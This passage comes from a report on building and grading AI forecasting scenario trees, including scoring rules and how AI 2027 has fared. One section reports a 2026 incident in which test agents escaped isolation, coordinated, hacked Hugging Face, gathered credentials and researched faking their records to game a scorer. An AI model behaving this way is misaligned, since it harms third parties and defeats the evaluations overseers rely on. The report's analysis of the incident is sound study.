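RAND discloses that language models did most of the drafting, with people directing and checking the work. That may have contributed to the mismatch over ARC-AGI-2, since a model can easily repeat what was true when its training ended. Human authors also forget to update tables, and preventing either mistake takes little effort. Each status note should have its own date, like the facts in a root node, and the author should check every threshold against the latest figures on the day the tree is published.

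### Testing one trigger against an event

An author can also test a trigger's wording on a past event. The Hugging Face attack is a good test for the conditional trees study's question of whether developers will shut down a costly AI system for seeking power.

The question by McCaslin and colleagues resolves yes if, by 2050, developers try to disable or destroy one of their own AI systems after it has autonomously shown at least one of seven "power-seeking behaviors". These include taking large amounts of computing power, taking over a bank account, manipulating people, interfering with weapons, and hacking. The system must have cost at least $5 million to develop.

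In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how ExploitGym was scored. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

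| Condition | What happened | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is the developer's own | OpenAI built the research model | Yes |
| It cost at least $5 million to develop | OpenAI gives no cost, but calls the model "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol | Almost certainly |
| It autonomously shows a listed behaviour | Agents hacked Hugging Face, which no person had told them to do | Yes |
| The developer then tries to disable or destroy it | OpenAI "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model | Probably |

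The last row comes from an update that OpenAI (2026) added to its first public statement on 28 July. METR did not examine OpenAI's response to the incident, so the evidence for it is the company's own account.

Taken literally, the question should resolve yes, 24 years before its deadline. "Disable" doesn't have to mean forever, so it doesn't matter that OpenAI still has the encrypted model and could switch it back on. A better objection is that this was hardly the event the question's author had in mind. The expert who suggested it spoke of "conflicts that cause you to shut down AI system". OpenAI lost a prototype it had never planned to release, and the agents were trying to pass a test. But some of them stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group, which is much closer to seeking power.

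The question defines power-seeking as a list of actions. This avoids arguments about motive, but it makes the conditions too broad. The shutdown only has to come after the behaviour, not because of it. A developer could tell a model to hack a practice target, retire it a year later to save money, and arguably satisfy every condition.

Small changes in wording would also change the answer. If the question required the developer to destroy the AI, or the AI to be in public use, July's events would not count. The study's short summary refers to an AI "costing >$5M", which a hurried reader could take as the cost of disabling it. On that reading, nobody outside OpenAI could resolve the question, because OpenAI reports "significant cost and delays" from its response without giving a figure, and much of the work went into securing its systems.

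A trigger should also give one deadline for the event and a later one for the evidence, as the example tree does for its capability score. Agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, but Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. If the question had expired on 15 July, the attack would have happened in time, but no outsider would have known about it.

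### When people react to the trigger

A published forecast can change what it describes, which is called *reflexivity*. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about how fast computer chips were improving. The chip industry adopted it as a shared schedule, and companies worked to keep to it because they expected their competitors to do the same. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

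Publishing a trigger can lead people to influence whether it is met, especially when they gain or lose by the result. Companies already have a reason to influence well-known tests, because high scores attract customers. For instance, Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public chatbot ranking but released a substantially different version. If a test score also determined whether a law applied, some developers would have a reason to score low instead.

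AI systems can react to published rules too. The agents in the July incident had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would check whether they had used the intended weakness to get each answer. They could already get the answers another way, and METR's understanding is that OpenAI's scorer would have accepted them. The check didn't exist, but to get past it the agents researched ways to fake their own records and attacked Hugging Face for clues. Anyone who publishes the exact rules of a test should now assume that the models taking it may read them.

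Reflexivity can also make evidence harder to get. METR worried that a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators after future incidents. It says this worry affected its judgment calls while drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. A trigger that automatically punished a company for disabling a dangerous model would make the problem worse, because the company might quietly limit access to the model instead, or keep using it.

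The risk of someone manipulating a trigger depends on what follows from it. Amazon won't change a $220 billion budget because of a threshold in a scenario tree, but it might if the same threshold determined its taxes. This gives planners another reason to separate reassessment from automatic action, because there is less to gain from manipulating a trigger that only prompts a reassessment.

### Remedies and their costs

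An author can reduce the risk from any one bad measure by using several. One question in the conditional trees study, about AI helping to develop AI, requires at least two of these three: published review articles written only by AI, commercial apps written only by AI, and a survey in which most leading engineers say they couldn't do their current research without AI.

Suppose each of three measures has a 10% chance of firing if the change has not happened and a 70% chance if it has. If their errors are independent, the rule for combining them gives these results.

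| Rule | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching a real change |
|---|---|---|
| One measure alone | 10% | 70% |
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 97.3% |
| At least two of three | 2.8% | 78.4% |
| All three | 0.1% | 34.3% |

Requiring two of three measures is better than relying on one in both columns. The power-seeking question accepts any one of seven behaviours, so it is unlikely to miss anything but easy to set off. The gain from requiring two of three depends on the measures being independent. If a model has seen the answers to three coding tests in its training data, all three scores will be too high, so it is better to combine different kinds of evidence. The author also has to define three measures and may wait months for the second one to arrive.

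A named judge can settle cases that the wording doesn't cover. Another question in the study is whether an AI exists that can plan and understands its own strategic position. It resolves yes if the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose definition it uses, is at least 90% confident that one does, and a panel takes over if he is unavailable. This is quick and cheap, but readers then have to forecast Carlsmith's opinion as well as the technology. A judge may also change their mind about what the words mean, or have ties to a company whose model is in question. Two judges and a tie-breaker, as in the example tree's rule for AI laws, reduce these risks but cost more.

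A trigger needs a fallback in case its measure stops being useful. A Metaculus question on whether AI can answer questions about a novel allows any test "comparable" to the one it names, and describes what the test's questions must be like. The forecast can then still be resolved if the original test disappears, but people can disagree about what is comparable, as the OSWorld dispute shows. Where a replacement already exists, it is safer to name it and its threshold in advance. Sarma and colleagues favour tests with fresh questions every month and tests whose questions stay secret. However, fresh questions make scores from different months harder to compare, and outsiders can't inspect secret ones.

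A trigger should allow the result "not clear" for when no fair reading gives an answer. For example, a Metaculus question on whether a machine can match graduate students in an exam resolves as "ambiguous" if nobody holds the exam. A "not clear" result differs from a residual branch because the world may well have taken a named branch without the measure showing it.

The author still has to give "not clear" a probability, and it may be more likely on some branches than on others. Suppose the capability index has a 10% chance of becoming unusable in a fast year, because the models outgrow its tests, and a 2% chance in a trend or slow year. With the example tree's original probabilities, the chance that it becomes unusable is

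(0.25 × 0.10) + (0.55 × 0.02) + (0.20 × 0.02) = 0.04

and the fast branch accounts for 0.025 of that, or 62.5%. A broken index would then be fairly good evidence of a fast year. The danger is that an author whose forecast is failing will declare the result unclear too readily, so somebody else should make that decision.

With these remedies, a power-seeking trigger for the example tree might read: "By 31 December 2027, a developer withdraws an AI model from its customers for at least 30 days because the model attacked a computer system that no person had told it to attack. The developer, or two of four newspapers named here, must report this by 31 January 2028. A named security researcher settles disputes, and a named deputy replaces her if necessary. If the developer withdraws a model after such an attack but the reason remains disputed, the result is 'not clear'."

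This wording excludes routine retirements and assigned hacking, and it doesn't depend on what the model cost. It would also exclude an exact repeat of July 2026, because the research model had no customers. Dropping the words about customers would include such cases, but the author would then depend on companies to disclose what happens to models the public has never heard of.

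## How to score a scenario tree

Once a trigger has a clear result, readers can check whether the base case happened. They can also judge the probabilities the author gave to the branches. If the trend branch happened, an author who gave it 55% and another who gave it 99% both named the right branch, but they made very different forecasts. A *scoring rule* turns the probabilities and the result into a number, so readers can compare the two forecasts.

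### Scoring the capability split

The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, adds up the squared errors over all the branches of a split:

Brier score = (p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²

Here p is the probability the author gave a branch, and o is 1 for the branch that happened and 0 for the others. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 2. The *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, uses this version. Some authors halve the result, so readers comparing scores have to check the scale.

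The *logarithmic score*, or log score, depends only on the branch that happened:

Log score = −ln(probability given to that branch)

It is also 0 for a perfect forecast, but it has no upper limit.

The first split of the example tree gives fast 25%, trend 55% and slow 20%. If the trend branch happens, the scores are

Brier score = 0.25² + (0.55 − 1)² + 0.20² = 0.305

Log score = −ln(0.55) ≈ 0.598

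Somebody who knew nothing about AI could have given each branch a probability of one third. The table compares that forecast's score with the tree's, and a lower score is better.

| Branch that happens | Brier, example tree | Brier, equal thirds | Log, example tree | Log, equal thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 0.305 | 0.667 | 0.598 | 1.099 |
| Fast | 0.905 | 0.667 | 1.386 | 1.099 |
| Slow | 1.005 | 0.667 | 1.609 | 1.099 |

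The tree beats equal thirds only if the trend branch happens. Even if all three of its probabilities are exactly right, it has a 45% chance of losing to a forecast that contains no information. Its expected Brier score in that case is

(0.25 × 0.905) + (0.55 × 0.305) + (0.20 × 1.005) = 0.595

which is only slightly better than 0.667. A single bad score is therefore weak evidence of a bad forecast.

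### Why honest probabilities score best

Suppose the author believes these probabilities but publishes 10%, 85% and 5% to look more decisive. If the trend branch happens, the Brier score improves to 0.035. But the scores for the other two branches get so much worse that, by the author's own beliefs, the expected Brier score rises from 0.595 to 0.730 and the expected log score rises from 0.997 to 1.264.

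Exaggerating worsens the expected Brier score by the sum of the squared differences between the published and believed probabilities, which here is 0.15² + 0.30² + 0.15² = 0.135. It worsens the expected log score by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. Both amounts are zero only if the author publishes what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule with this property *strictly proper*.

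Some scoring rules that seem natural don't favour honest forecasts. A grader could use the probability the author gave to the branch that happened as the score, with higher being better. The author would then expect 0.405 for an honest forecast and 0.55 for claiming certainty in the trend branch. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows the same problem with a fair die, where a forecaster scores higher on average by giving a six 5% than by giving the honest 17%. Checking only whether the most likely branch happened isn't enough either, because a 34% favourite and a 99% favourite get the same credit.

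Prizes can also undermine a good scoring rule. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes football prediction tournaments in the mathematics department at York. If only the winner gets a prize, players in second or third place do better to gamble on extreme forecasts near the end. A commentator who wants to be famous for correctly predicting one dramatic year has a similar incentive, whatever rule the grader uses.

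### Whole paths and near misses

The log and Brier scores sometimes disagree. In MacKay's example, Brazil beats Ghana in an imaginary match. One forecaster gave 50% to a Brazil win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss, and another gave 55%, 45% and 0%. The log score favours the second, who gave the actual result more probability. The Brier score favours the first, because the second put so much probability on a draw. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) notes that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so an author should choose the score before seeing any results.

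The log score suits trees better than the Brier score because a path's total score doesn't depend on the order of the splits. The path "slow, cut" has a probability of 8%. In the tree's original order, its log score is −ln(0.20) − ln(0.40) ≈ 2.53. In the redrawn tree, which splits on spending first, it is −ln(0.175) − ln(0.457), again about 2.53. The Brier scores of the two splits add up to 1.73 in the first order and 1.88 in the second, although the forecast is the same.

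The log score heavily penalizes false certainty. According to Metaculus, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if right and loses 2.3 if wrong. A forecast of 0% for something that happens receives an infinite penalty, so the site limits yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. A tree's author should likewise never give the residual branch 0%.

Neither the Brier score nor the log score takes into account how close a forecast was to the outcome. Suppose two authors each gave a fast year 20%, and it happens. The first gave 70% to trend and 10% to slow, and the second gave the reverse. Both get a Brier score of 1.14 and a log score of 1.61, though the first was closer. The *ranked probability score*, which *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) defines for any number of ordered outcomes, measures closeness by comparing running totals. From slow to fast, the first author's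 totals are 10%, 80% and 100%, and the correct ones are 0%, 0% and 100%, so the score is 0.10² + 0.80² = 0.65. The second author scores 0.70² + 0.80² = 1.13.

### Comparing a tree with a trend line

A forecast that gives each branch a one-third probability is easy to beat. Epoch AI's trend line for the capability index is a more useful baseline, because anyone could have extended it, and comparing against it tests whether the author's judgment added anything. The line and its prediction interval imply probabilities of roughly 3% for fast, 50% for trend and 47% for slow.

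| Branch that happens | Brier, example tree | Brier, trend line | Log, example tree | Log, trend line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 0.305 | 0.472 | 0.598 | 0.693 |
| Fast | 0.905 | 1.412 | 1.386 | 3.507 |
| Slow | 1.005 | 0.532 | 1.609 | 0.755 |

The tree would score better than the trend line in a year of fast or on-trend progress, and much worse in a slow year. This comparison tests the author's main departure from the data, which was to treat Claude Fable 5.2's record as a possible sign of faster progress.

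The trend line has to start from the same facts as the tree. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey that asked for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of it was several months old. Epoch AI later put the starting figure at about $6.4 billion. Tripling the old figure gives $14.1 billion and tripling the newer one gives $19.2 billion, so a forecaster could beat the first trend line just by having read more recent news. (The actual figure was $30.4 billion.)

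Some trend lines give only a single number, such as an index of 184. A grader can score these with the *continuous ranked probability score*, which compares running totals at every possible value of the index instead of at two thresholds. Gneiting and Raftery explain that it equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number, so a grader can compare the trend line with an author's full range of probabilities. It also avoids treating 183 and 184 as sharply different, but the author has to supply a probability for every range of scores.

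### Branches the world did not take

In the example tree, the estimated chance of a spending cut is 5% in a fast year, 15% in a trend year and 40% in a slow year. If the year follows the trend, we can compare only the 15% estimate with the outcome. An author who had written 95% instead of 40% for a slow year would get the same log score for the path "trend, no cut".

Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) applies this principle to pairs of questions. In its example, forecasters gave Alphabet a 56% chance of falling below $1 trillion in market value if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and 44% if it did not. If Bing does not reach 5%, Metaculus scores only the 44% forecast.

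This is more serious when readers act on the forecast. Suppose an adviser is 95% sure what will happen if a ministry refuses a subsidy, but considers two outcomes equally likely if it grants one. The adviser expects a log score (lower is better) of about 0.20 if the ministry refuses and 0.69 if it grants the subsidy. By falsely predicting that a subsidy would lead to disaster, the adviser can scare the ministry into refusing, and nobody will score that prediction because the subsidy was never granted.

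In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) prove that ordinary proper scores generally can't guarantee correct forecasts when the forecast influences the result. They call a conditional forecast *observationally correct* if it is right for every branch that could still happen after it is published, and *counterfactually correct* if it is right for the branches that could no longer happen. One of their remedies, which works under certain conditions, is to reward the adviser partly for how well the decision turns out.

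Researchers can run both branches of a simulation, as Lee and colleagues do with Freeciv, but they can observe only one branch of real history. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, had a programme on questions such as how history would have differed if someone had acted differently on a certain date, because analysts need the answers to learn from failures. A tree's author can still build a record over many trees. Among the forecasts of about 40% whose conditions came true, about 40% of the predicted events should have happened. A good record makes the untested estimates more believable, though it can't show that any one of them was right.

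### How many results a record needs

The example tree produces only three results, so its score depends mostly on luck. MacKay imagines a forecaster who is always ten percentage points off, for instance by saying 60% when the true chance is 50%. Over 100 questions, this forecaster has about a 16% chance of getting a better Brier score than someone who knows the true probabilities. Over 400 questions, the chance falls to about 2%. Over three questions, it is 50%, because the forecaster scores better whenever at least two of the three events happen.

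Two real forecasters can also be hard to rank. MacKay calculates that if their probabilities typically differ by ten percentage points, their average scores over 100 yes-or-no questions must differ by more than about 0.02 (on his halved scale) before luck is an unlikely explanation. He won his department's first tournament, which covered 64 matches, by 0.002 and concluded that he had probably been lucky.

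An author who re-roots a tree with three splits every six months gets six results a year and would need almost 17 years to collect 100. Adding smaller triggers is faster, but they must be reasonably independent, because four questions about the same index in successive months mostly repeat one result. Metaculus reduces the weight of closely related questions in its tournaments, and a tree's author could do the same if the weights are fixed in advance. Pooling many authors' trees also gives more results, but these show whether the method works and provide little information about any one author.

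### Right branch, right order, right time

Graders often combine three questions that should be answered separately: whether the world took the predicted branch, whether events happened in the predicted order, and whether they happened when predicted.

Suppose a story predicts that a technology company will cut its spending in February, an AI start-up will fail in April, Congress will hold hearings in June and the capability index will stall in September. If everything happens three months late, the order is right but every date is wrong. If the hearings come in February and the cut in June, with the other two events on schedule, half the dates are right. But the explanation may be wrong, because the story presented the hearings as a response to the failure, which now comes after them. A simple test of order is to count how many pairs of events came in the predicted sequence. The late version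 gets six out of six and the rearranged one gets three.

Timing should be scored separately because forecasters often expect events too early. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review that grades its own forecasts, predicted in 2018 that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. It graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls, according to State of AI Report (2026). A fair grade would keep the miss and add that the event came up to three years late.

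An event that happens after its deadline should still count as a miss, even if the delay is recorded too. Without a deadline, an author can answer every failure with "not yet". Events that still haven't happened should also stay in the timing results, marked "at least six months late", for example. If a grader averages only the delays of events that did happen, the result will understate how late the scenario's events were.

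### Fixing the grading rules beforehand

A grader who picks the rules after seeing the results can make the same tree look good or bad, so the author should publish the rules with the tree. The rules for the example tree could be as follows.

| Matter to settle | Rule |
|---|---|
| Score | Log score for the whole path, and Brier score for each split |
| Comparison | Equal chances for all branches, plus the trend line for the capability split |
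| Forecast that counts | The probabilities published on 5 December 2026, with any updates scored separately |
| Data | The first figure available on the trigger's reading date, unless it contains an obvious error |
| Unclear results | A separate outcome if the author gave "not clear" a probability; otherwise left out and counted in the report |
| Graders | Two people other than the author, who publish their reasons |

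The rule on updates matters because an author who raises the trend branch to 98% in December 2027 will appear to have known all along. Good Judgment Open scores the forecast in force on each day and averages the scores. If a question closes early and the average covers only the days before it closed, forecasters can improve their scores by starting near 100% and going lower later. Metaculus gives the example of whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve yes at any time but no only at the end. Metaculus therefore averages over the whole planned period. The question about a federal AI law can also resolve yes early but no only at the end.

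Data can change after grading. Epoch AI first reported a best OSWorld score of 66.3% for the end of 2025 and later corrected it to 72.6%, which would have reversed the result of any trigger set at 70%. Good Judgment Open normally ignores revisions to the first published figure, but makes an exception for plain errors, such as when a United Nations publication overstated figures for Pakistan a thousandfold. A measure can also disappear. The same survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI persuasion, but OpenAI dropped the category, so the question had no valid answer.

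Partial credit raises a score without improving the forecasts. State of AI Report counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses among the 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025. The success rate is 48%, or 57% if each partial counts as half a hit. For the ten forecasts made in 2025, half credit more than doubles the rate, from 20% to 45%. A partial can mean the right event at the wrong size, the right trend with the wrong company, or a threshold that the world approached but didn't reach. The report publishes its reasons and advises readers to treat partials with suspicion, but an author can avoid most partials by splitting compound claims. "A Chinese company will take the capability record by June" claims both that a new company will take the record and that the company will be Chinese, and each claim can have its own probability.

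Vague wording has a similar effect, because a generous grader can usually find a reading that fits. *AI 2027* said that coding agents would take instructions through Slack, Teams and similar programs. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) judged the "spirit of the prediction" correct because people were giving agents more autonomy, although it did not find especially heavy use of those programs. *AI 2027* also said that developers would by then update their models "frequently", and the project counted this in the scenario's favour because new models were coming out more often. A reader objected that the story never defined "frequently", and had taken it to mean something closer to daily or weekly retraining.

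### Grading a story without probabilities

A grader can't calculate a Brier or log score for a story like *AI 2027* because it doesn't give a probability for each event. The AI Futures Project instead estimates a *pace of progress*. If a story predicts that a benchmark score will rise by 20 points in a year and it rises by 13, progress is at 65% of the predicted pace. The project grades qualitative claims separately, in words.

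The overall pace depends on how the grader averages. AI Futures Project got 58% to 66% by averaging over categories such as revenue and computing power, and 75% to 84% by averaging over individual predictions. The second method gives a lot of weight to computing power, which accounts for seven of the 15 predictions. The project preferred the first method and gave a sensible reason in a footnote. That choice made its own story look worse, but a sceptic would find it more reassuring if the project had announced it before the results. Later in 2026 a new evaluation put the pace at about 70% to 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

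A pace is useful for adjusting the story's later dates, but it doesn't measure how good the forecast was. It doesn't account for caution or overconfidence, and bold and safe claims count equally. AI Futures Project concedes that one passage it graded, on how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true when *AI 2027* came out. A grader can correct for this by leaving out claims that were already true at publication and comparing each number in the story with a trend line from that date.

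Omissions are harder to grade because they don't appear in a list of the story's claims. A story can get every included event right and still miss the most important one of the year. Someone who hasn't read the story could list the ten biggest AI events of the period before grading starts, and the grader could then count how many the story includes.

An author who prefers to write a story can make grading much easier by choosing 20 checkable claims before publication and giving each a probability in an appendix. The story can then omit percentages, and the grader can still use the ordinary scores.

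## How published AI scenarios have fared

*AI 2027* has the fullest record of any published AI scenario, because its authors have graded it twice and outsiders have graded it too. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It found that progress on the quantities it could measure had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, though results for individual quantities varied widely.

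| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue (latest month × 12) | $18 billion at the end of 2025 | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
| Leading company's market value | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion at OpenAI in October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start | 3–9 months | 0–2 months among US companies |
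| Largest training run | Keeps growing | Probably no run much larger than GPT-4.5's, which came out in February 2025 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose by 2.5 points, about a fifth of the predicted 13. Flaws in the test may partly explain the shortfall, since OpenAI's audit implied that even perfect work could score as low as 84%.

Another result depends on which forecast the grader compares progress against. The AI Futures Project published a graph of the path it expected for the 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five, but the graph contained an error. Progress on this measure was 66% as fast as the mistaken graph showed and 104% as fast as the project's forecasting model implied.

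The story's qualitative predictions were more accurate than its numerical ones. Agents that book trips and order food struggled to find users in 2025, as predicted, while coding agents began to change programmers' work. The story may have been wrong that chatbots would no longer misbehave as badly as in 2023 and 2024 unless users provoked them. xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025, although this was partly because of what users had asked it.

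When the AI Futures Project graded the story again in August 2026, the pace had risen to between 70% and 90%. But the project had changed the list of predictions, dropping the benchmark scores for mid-2025 and the computing power figures for late 2025, so some of the increase may come from the new list.

The project called the chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate and the one on mid-2026 more of a miss. The mid-2026 chapter has China's government merging the country's AI projects and making computing power a priority, but the project had seen no sign of either. The chapter was about right on how far China trails the leading American models, which was six months in the story and seven in reality. The biggest error concerned public worry about AI, which a survey showed had barely changed.

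### What a slower pace does to a window

To turn a pace into a date, the reader divides by it. An event that the story places in month 18 arrives in month

18 / 0.65 ≈ 27.7

or near month 28, long after an 18-month tree has ended. Multiplying instead shows how much of the story fits into the window.

| Pace | Event due in month 6 arrives in | Event due in month 18 arrives in | Part of the story that happens within 18 months |
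|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Month 10 | Month 31 | First 10 months |
| 65% | Month 9 | Month 28 | First 12 months |
| 75% | Month 8 | Month 24 | First 13–14 months |
| 90% | Month 7 | Month 20 | First 16 months |

The committee vote in *AI 2027* would move from October 2027 to early 2029 at 65% of the scenario's pace, and to the summer of 2028 at 75%.

This calculation assumes that everything slows down by the same factor, which can't be true of elections, budgets and investor calls. Suppose the author of the example tree expects an impressive new model in April 2027, four months after the root node. At 65% of the pace, it arrives in June. The technology companies still publish their spending guidance by mid-May, so they now decide on spending before seeing the model. A slower pace can therefore change the order of events as well as their dates, which can change people's reasons for acting.

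The pace may also change. In February, the AI Futures Project calculated that, at a steady 65% of the scenario's pace, the rapid advance from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. It then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### The disputed speed-up of research

The lowest grade was for *uplift*, forecasters' term for how much AI speeds up AI research. This measure matters most to the story, and its pace was only about 17%.

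Most of the shortfall comes from the assumed starting point. When *AI 2027* came out, METR had not yet published its trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. The *AI 2027* team later lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025. By the end of 2025, it thought uplift had risen to about the level it had originally assumed for the start of the scenario.

A hypothetical example shows why the grade is hard to interpret. Suppose a scenario starts with an uplift of 1.30 and predicts 1.60 a year later. At the end of the year the uplift is 1.35, and new evidence shows that it was actually 1.10 at the start.

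Pace from the original start = (1.35 − 1.30) / (1.60 − 1.30) ≈ 17%

Pace from the corrected start = (1.35 − 1.10) / (1.60 − 1.30) ≈ 83%

The first figure shows that uplift is well below the level in the scenario, and the second shows that it is growing almost as fast as the scenario predicted. The AI Futures Project accepts that uplift is behind schedule but says "pace" is a less natural description for uplift than for the other measures. Estimating when uplift will reach 2 requires both its current level and its rate of growth.

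Neither is easy to measure. A METR study from February 2026 found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but METR thought this estimate was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported being 1.25 times as fast in September 2025 and 4 times as fast in April 2026, and they may well overestimate. In August Kokotajlo settled on an estimate of 2 times. These figures cover only coding. Research as a whole speeds up less because experiments have to wait for computing power.

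### The story in late 2026

By November, the measure on which the story had seemed least accurate looked like one of its most accurate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a study that METR did inside Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration.

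In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which would put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

They responded much as the reader of a scenario tree would, by keeping only the model's simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In half of those futures, a "Superhuman AI Researcher" arrives by February 2027. The term means AI so good at research that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give it up. When they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 in May, the median date moved later.

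This is the same method as crossing out the impossible paths of the example tree. But an observation that rules out more than 96% of the paths also gives reason to doubt the model that produced them. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but could not reach a firm conclusion, so they also used several simpler extrapolations, most of which pointed to the second half of 2027. The forecasters all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of AI that can do all office work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

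Kokotajlo's dates had already been moving closer. The forecasts below are for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives the figures for the first two dates, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives those for the last.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder |
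|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 |

Anyone who slowed the *AI 2027* timeline to 65% of its pace in February would therefore have had to speed it up again by the autumn. Its authors also still disagree. In August, Lifland's median was January 2030, more than two years later than Kokotajlo's.

Two critics objected to the November update within two weeks. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely confirmed METR's findings but thought people were inferring too much from them. In his view, faster AI research doesn't show that AI will soon surpass people at everything else, because other fields may need data that researchers can't collect quickly. He also suspects that some of the acceleration comes from Anthropic having more computing power for experiments. The first objection matters most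 for when superintelligence arrives, and the METR report contains no evidence against it.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) derives 80% time horizons from figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. The 80% horizons in *AI 2027* are more than 100 times as long. In one comparison, extrapolating from benchmarks gives 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's data gives about 12 minutes.

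This is a somewhat unfair way to grade *AI 2027*, because the story's time horizons referred to METR's cleaner test tasks. But it is a very useful warning about what they mean for office work. Naam discusses the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two, which would reconcile his figures with METR's. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic had METR remove some of the most important evidence from its report.

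Revenue is easier to check, and actual revenue has exceeded the scenario's figure. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The AI Futures Project had used OpenAI for this comparison in February, so the two checks matched "OpenBrain", the scenario's leading company, to different real companies.

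### A tracker of 53 predictions

An independent tracker divides *AI 2027* into 53 predictions and gives each a status. In April 2026 the count was as follows.

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three rows add up to 27 predictions, or 51% of the total. The share rises to 61% without the nine predictions that nobody can test yet, and to 87% if the "emerging" ones are also left out.

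"Emerging" is the least informative label because it can apply both to a prediction that is starting to come true and to one that is overdue. The tracker's owner says most of the capability predictions are running behind, but only four of the 53 are labelled as behind, so some of the late ones are probably under "emerging". "On track" is a forecast, not a result, and "confirmed" doesn't distinguish easy predictions from bold ones.

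The tracker's most interesting finding is its owner's view that risks have arrived before the general abilities that were supposed to produce them. Anthropic reported in spring 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws on its own. In the story, Agent-2 reaches this ability about a year later. A single percentage for the pace doesn't show this difference, which would matter more than the average to a government preparing for AI-driven hacking.

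### Two scenario sets against 2026

Two predictions in the "Plateau" scenario from the Centre for Future Generations can be checked by December 2026, and both are wrong. The first was that investment in AI would dry up by late 2026, but the four largest spenders raised their spending plans during the year. The second was that AI progress would be slowing, but in November the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was six points above the trend line. The scenario splits into its two endings at a huge training run, which isn't due until early 2027.

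These misses are little evidence about the think tank's judgment, because it never claimed that Plateau was likely and published four other scenarios beside it. But they help a reader narrow down which future is coming. Events have not followed the Plateau branch on the dates in the story, which leaves eight of the ten endings. The think tank also sorted its scenarios by whether AI research speeds itself up, among other questions, and METR's report supports those in which it does.

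The British government's 2023 scenarios are set in 2030, so none of them has failed or come true yet. They put AI use and job losses on a single scale, where a future with growing use and few lost jobs is hard to place. The 2026 edition separates the two, and events support that decision. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than most forecasters had expected, but has not yet had a large effect on employment.

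### Records of other forecasters

In a survey at the start of 2025, 421 people forecast how AI would develop that year. Epoch AI analysed the answers after the year ended.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
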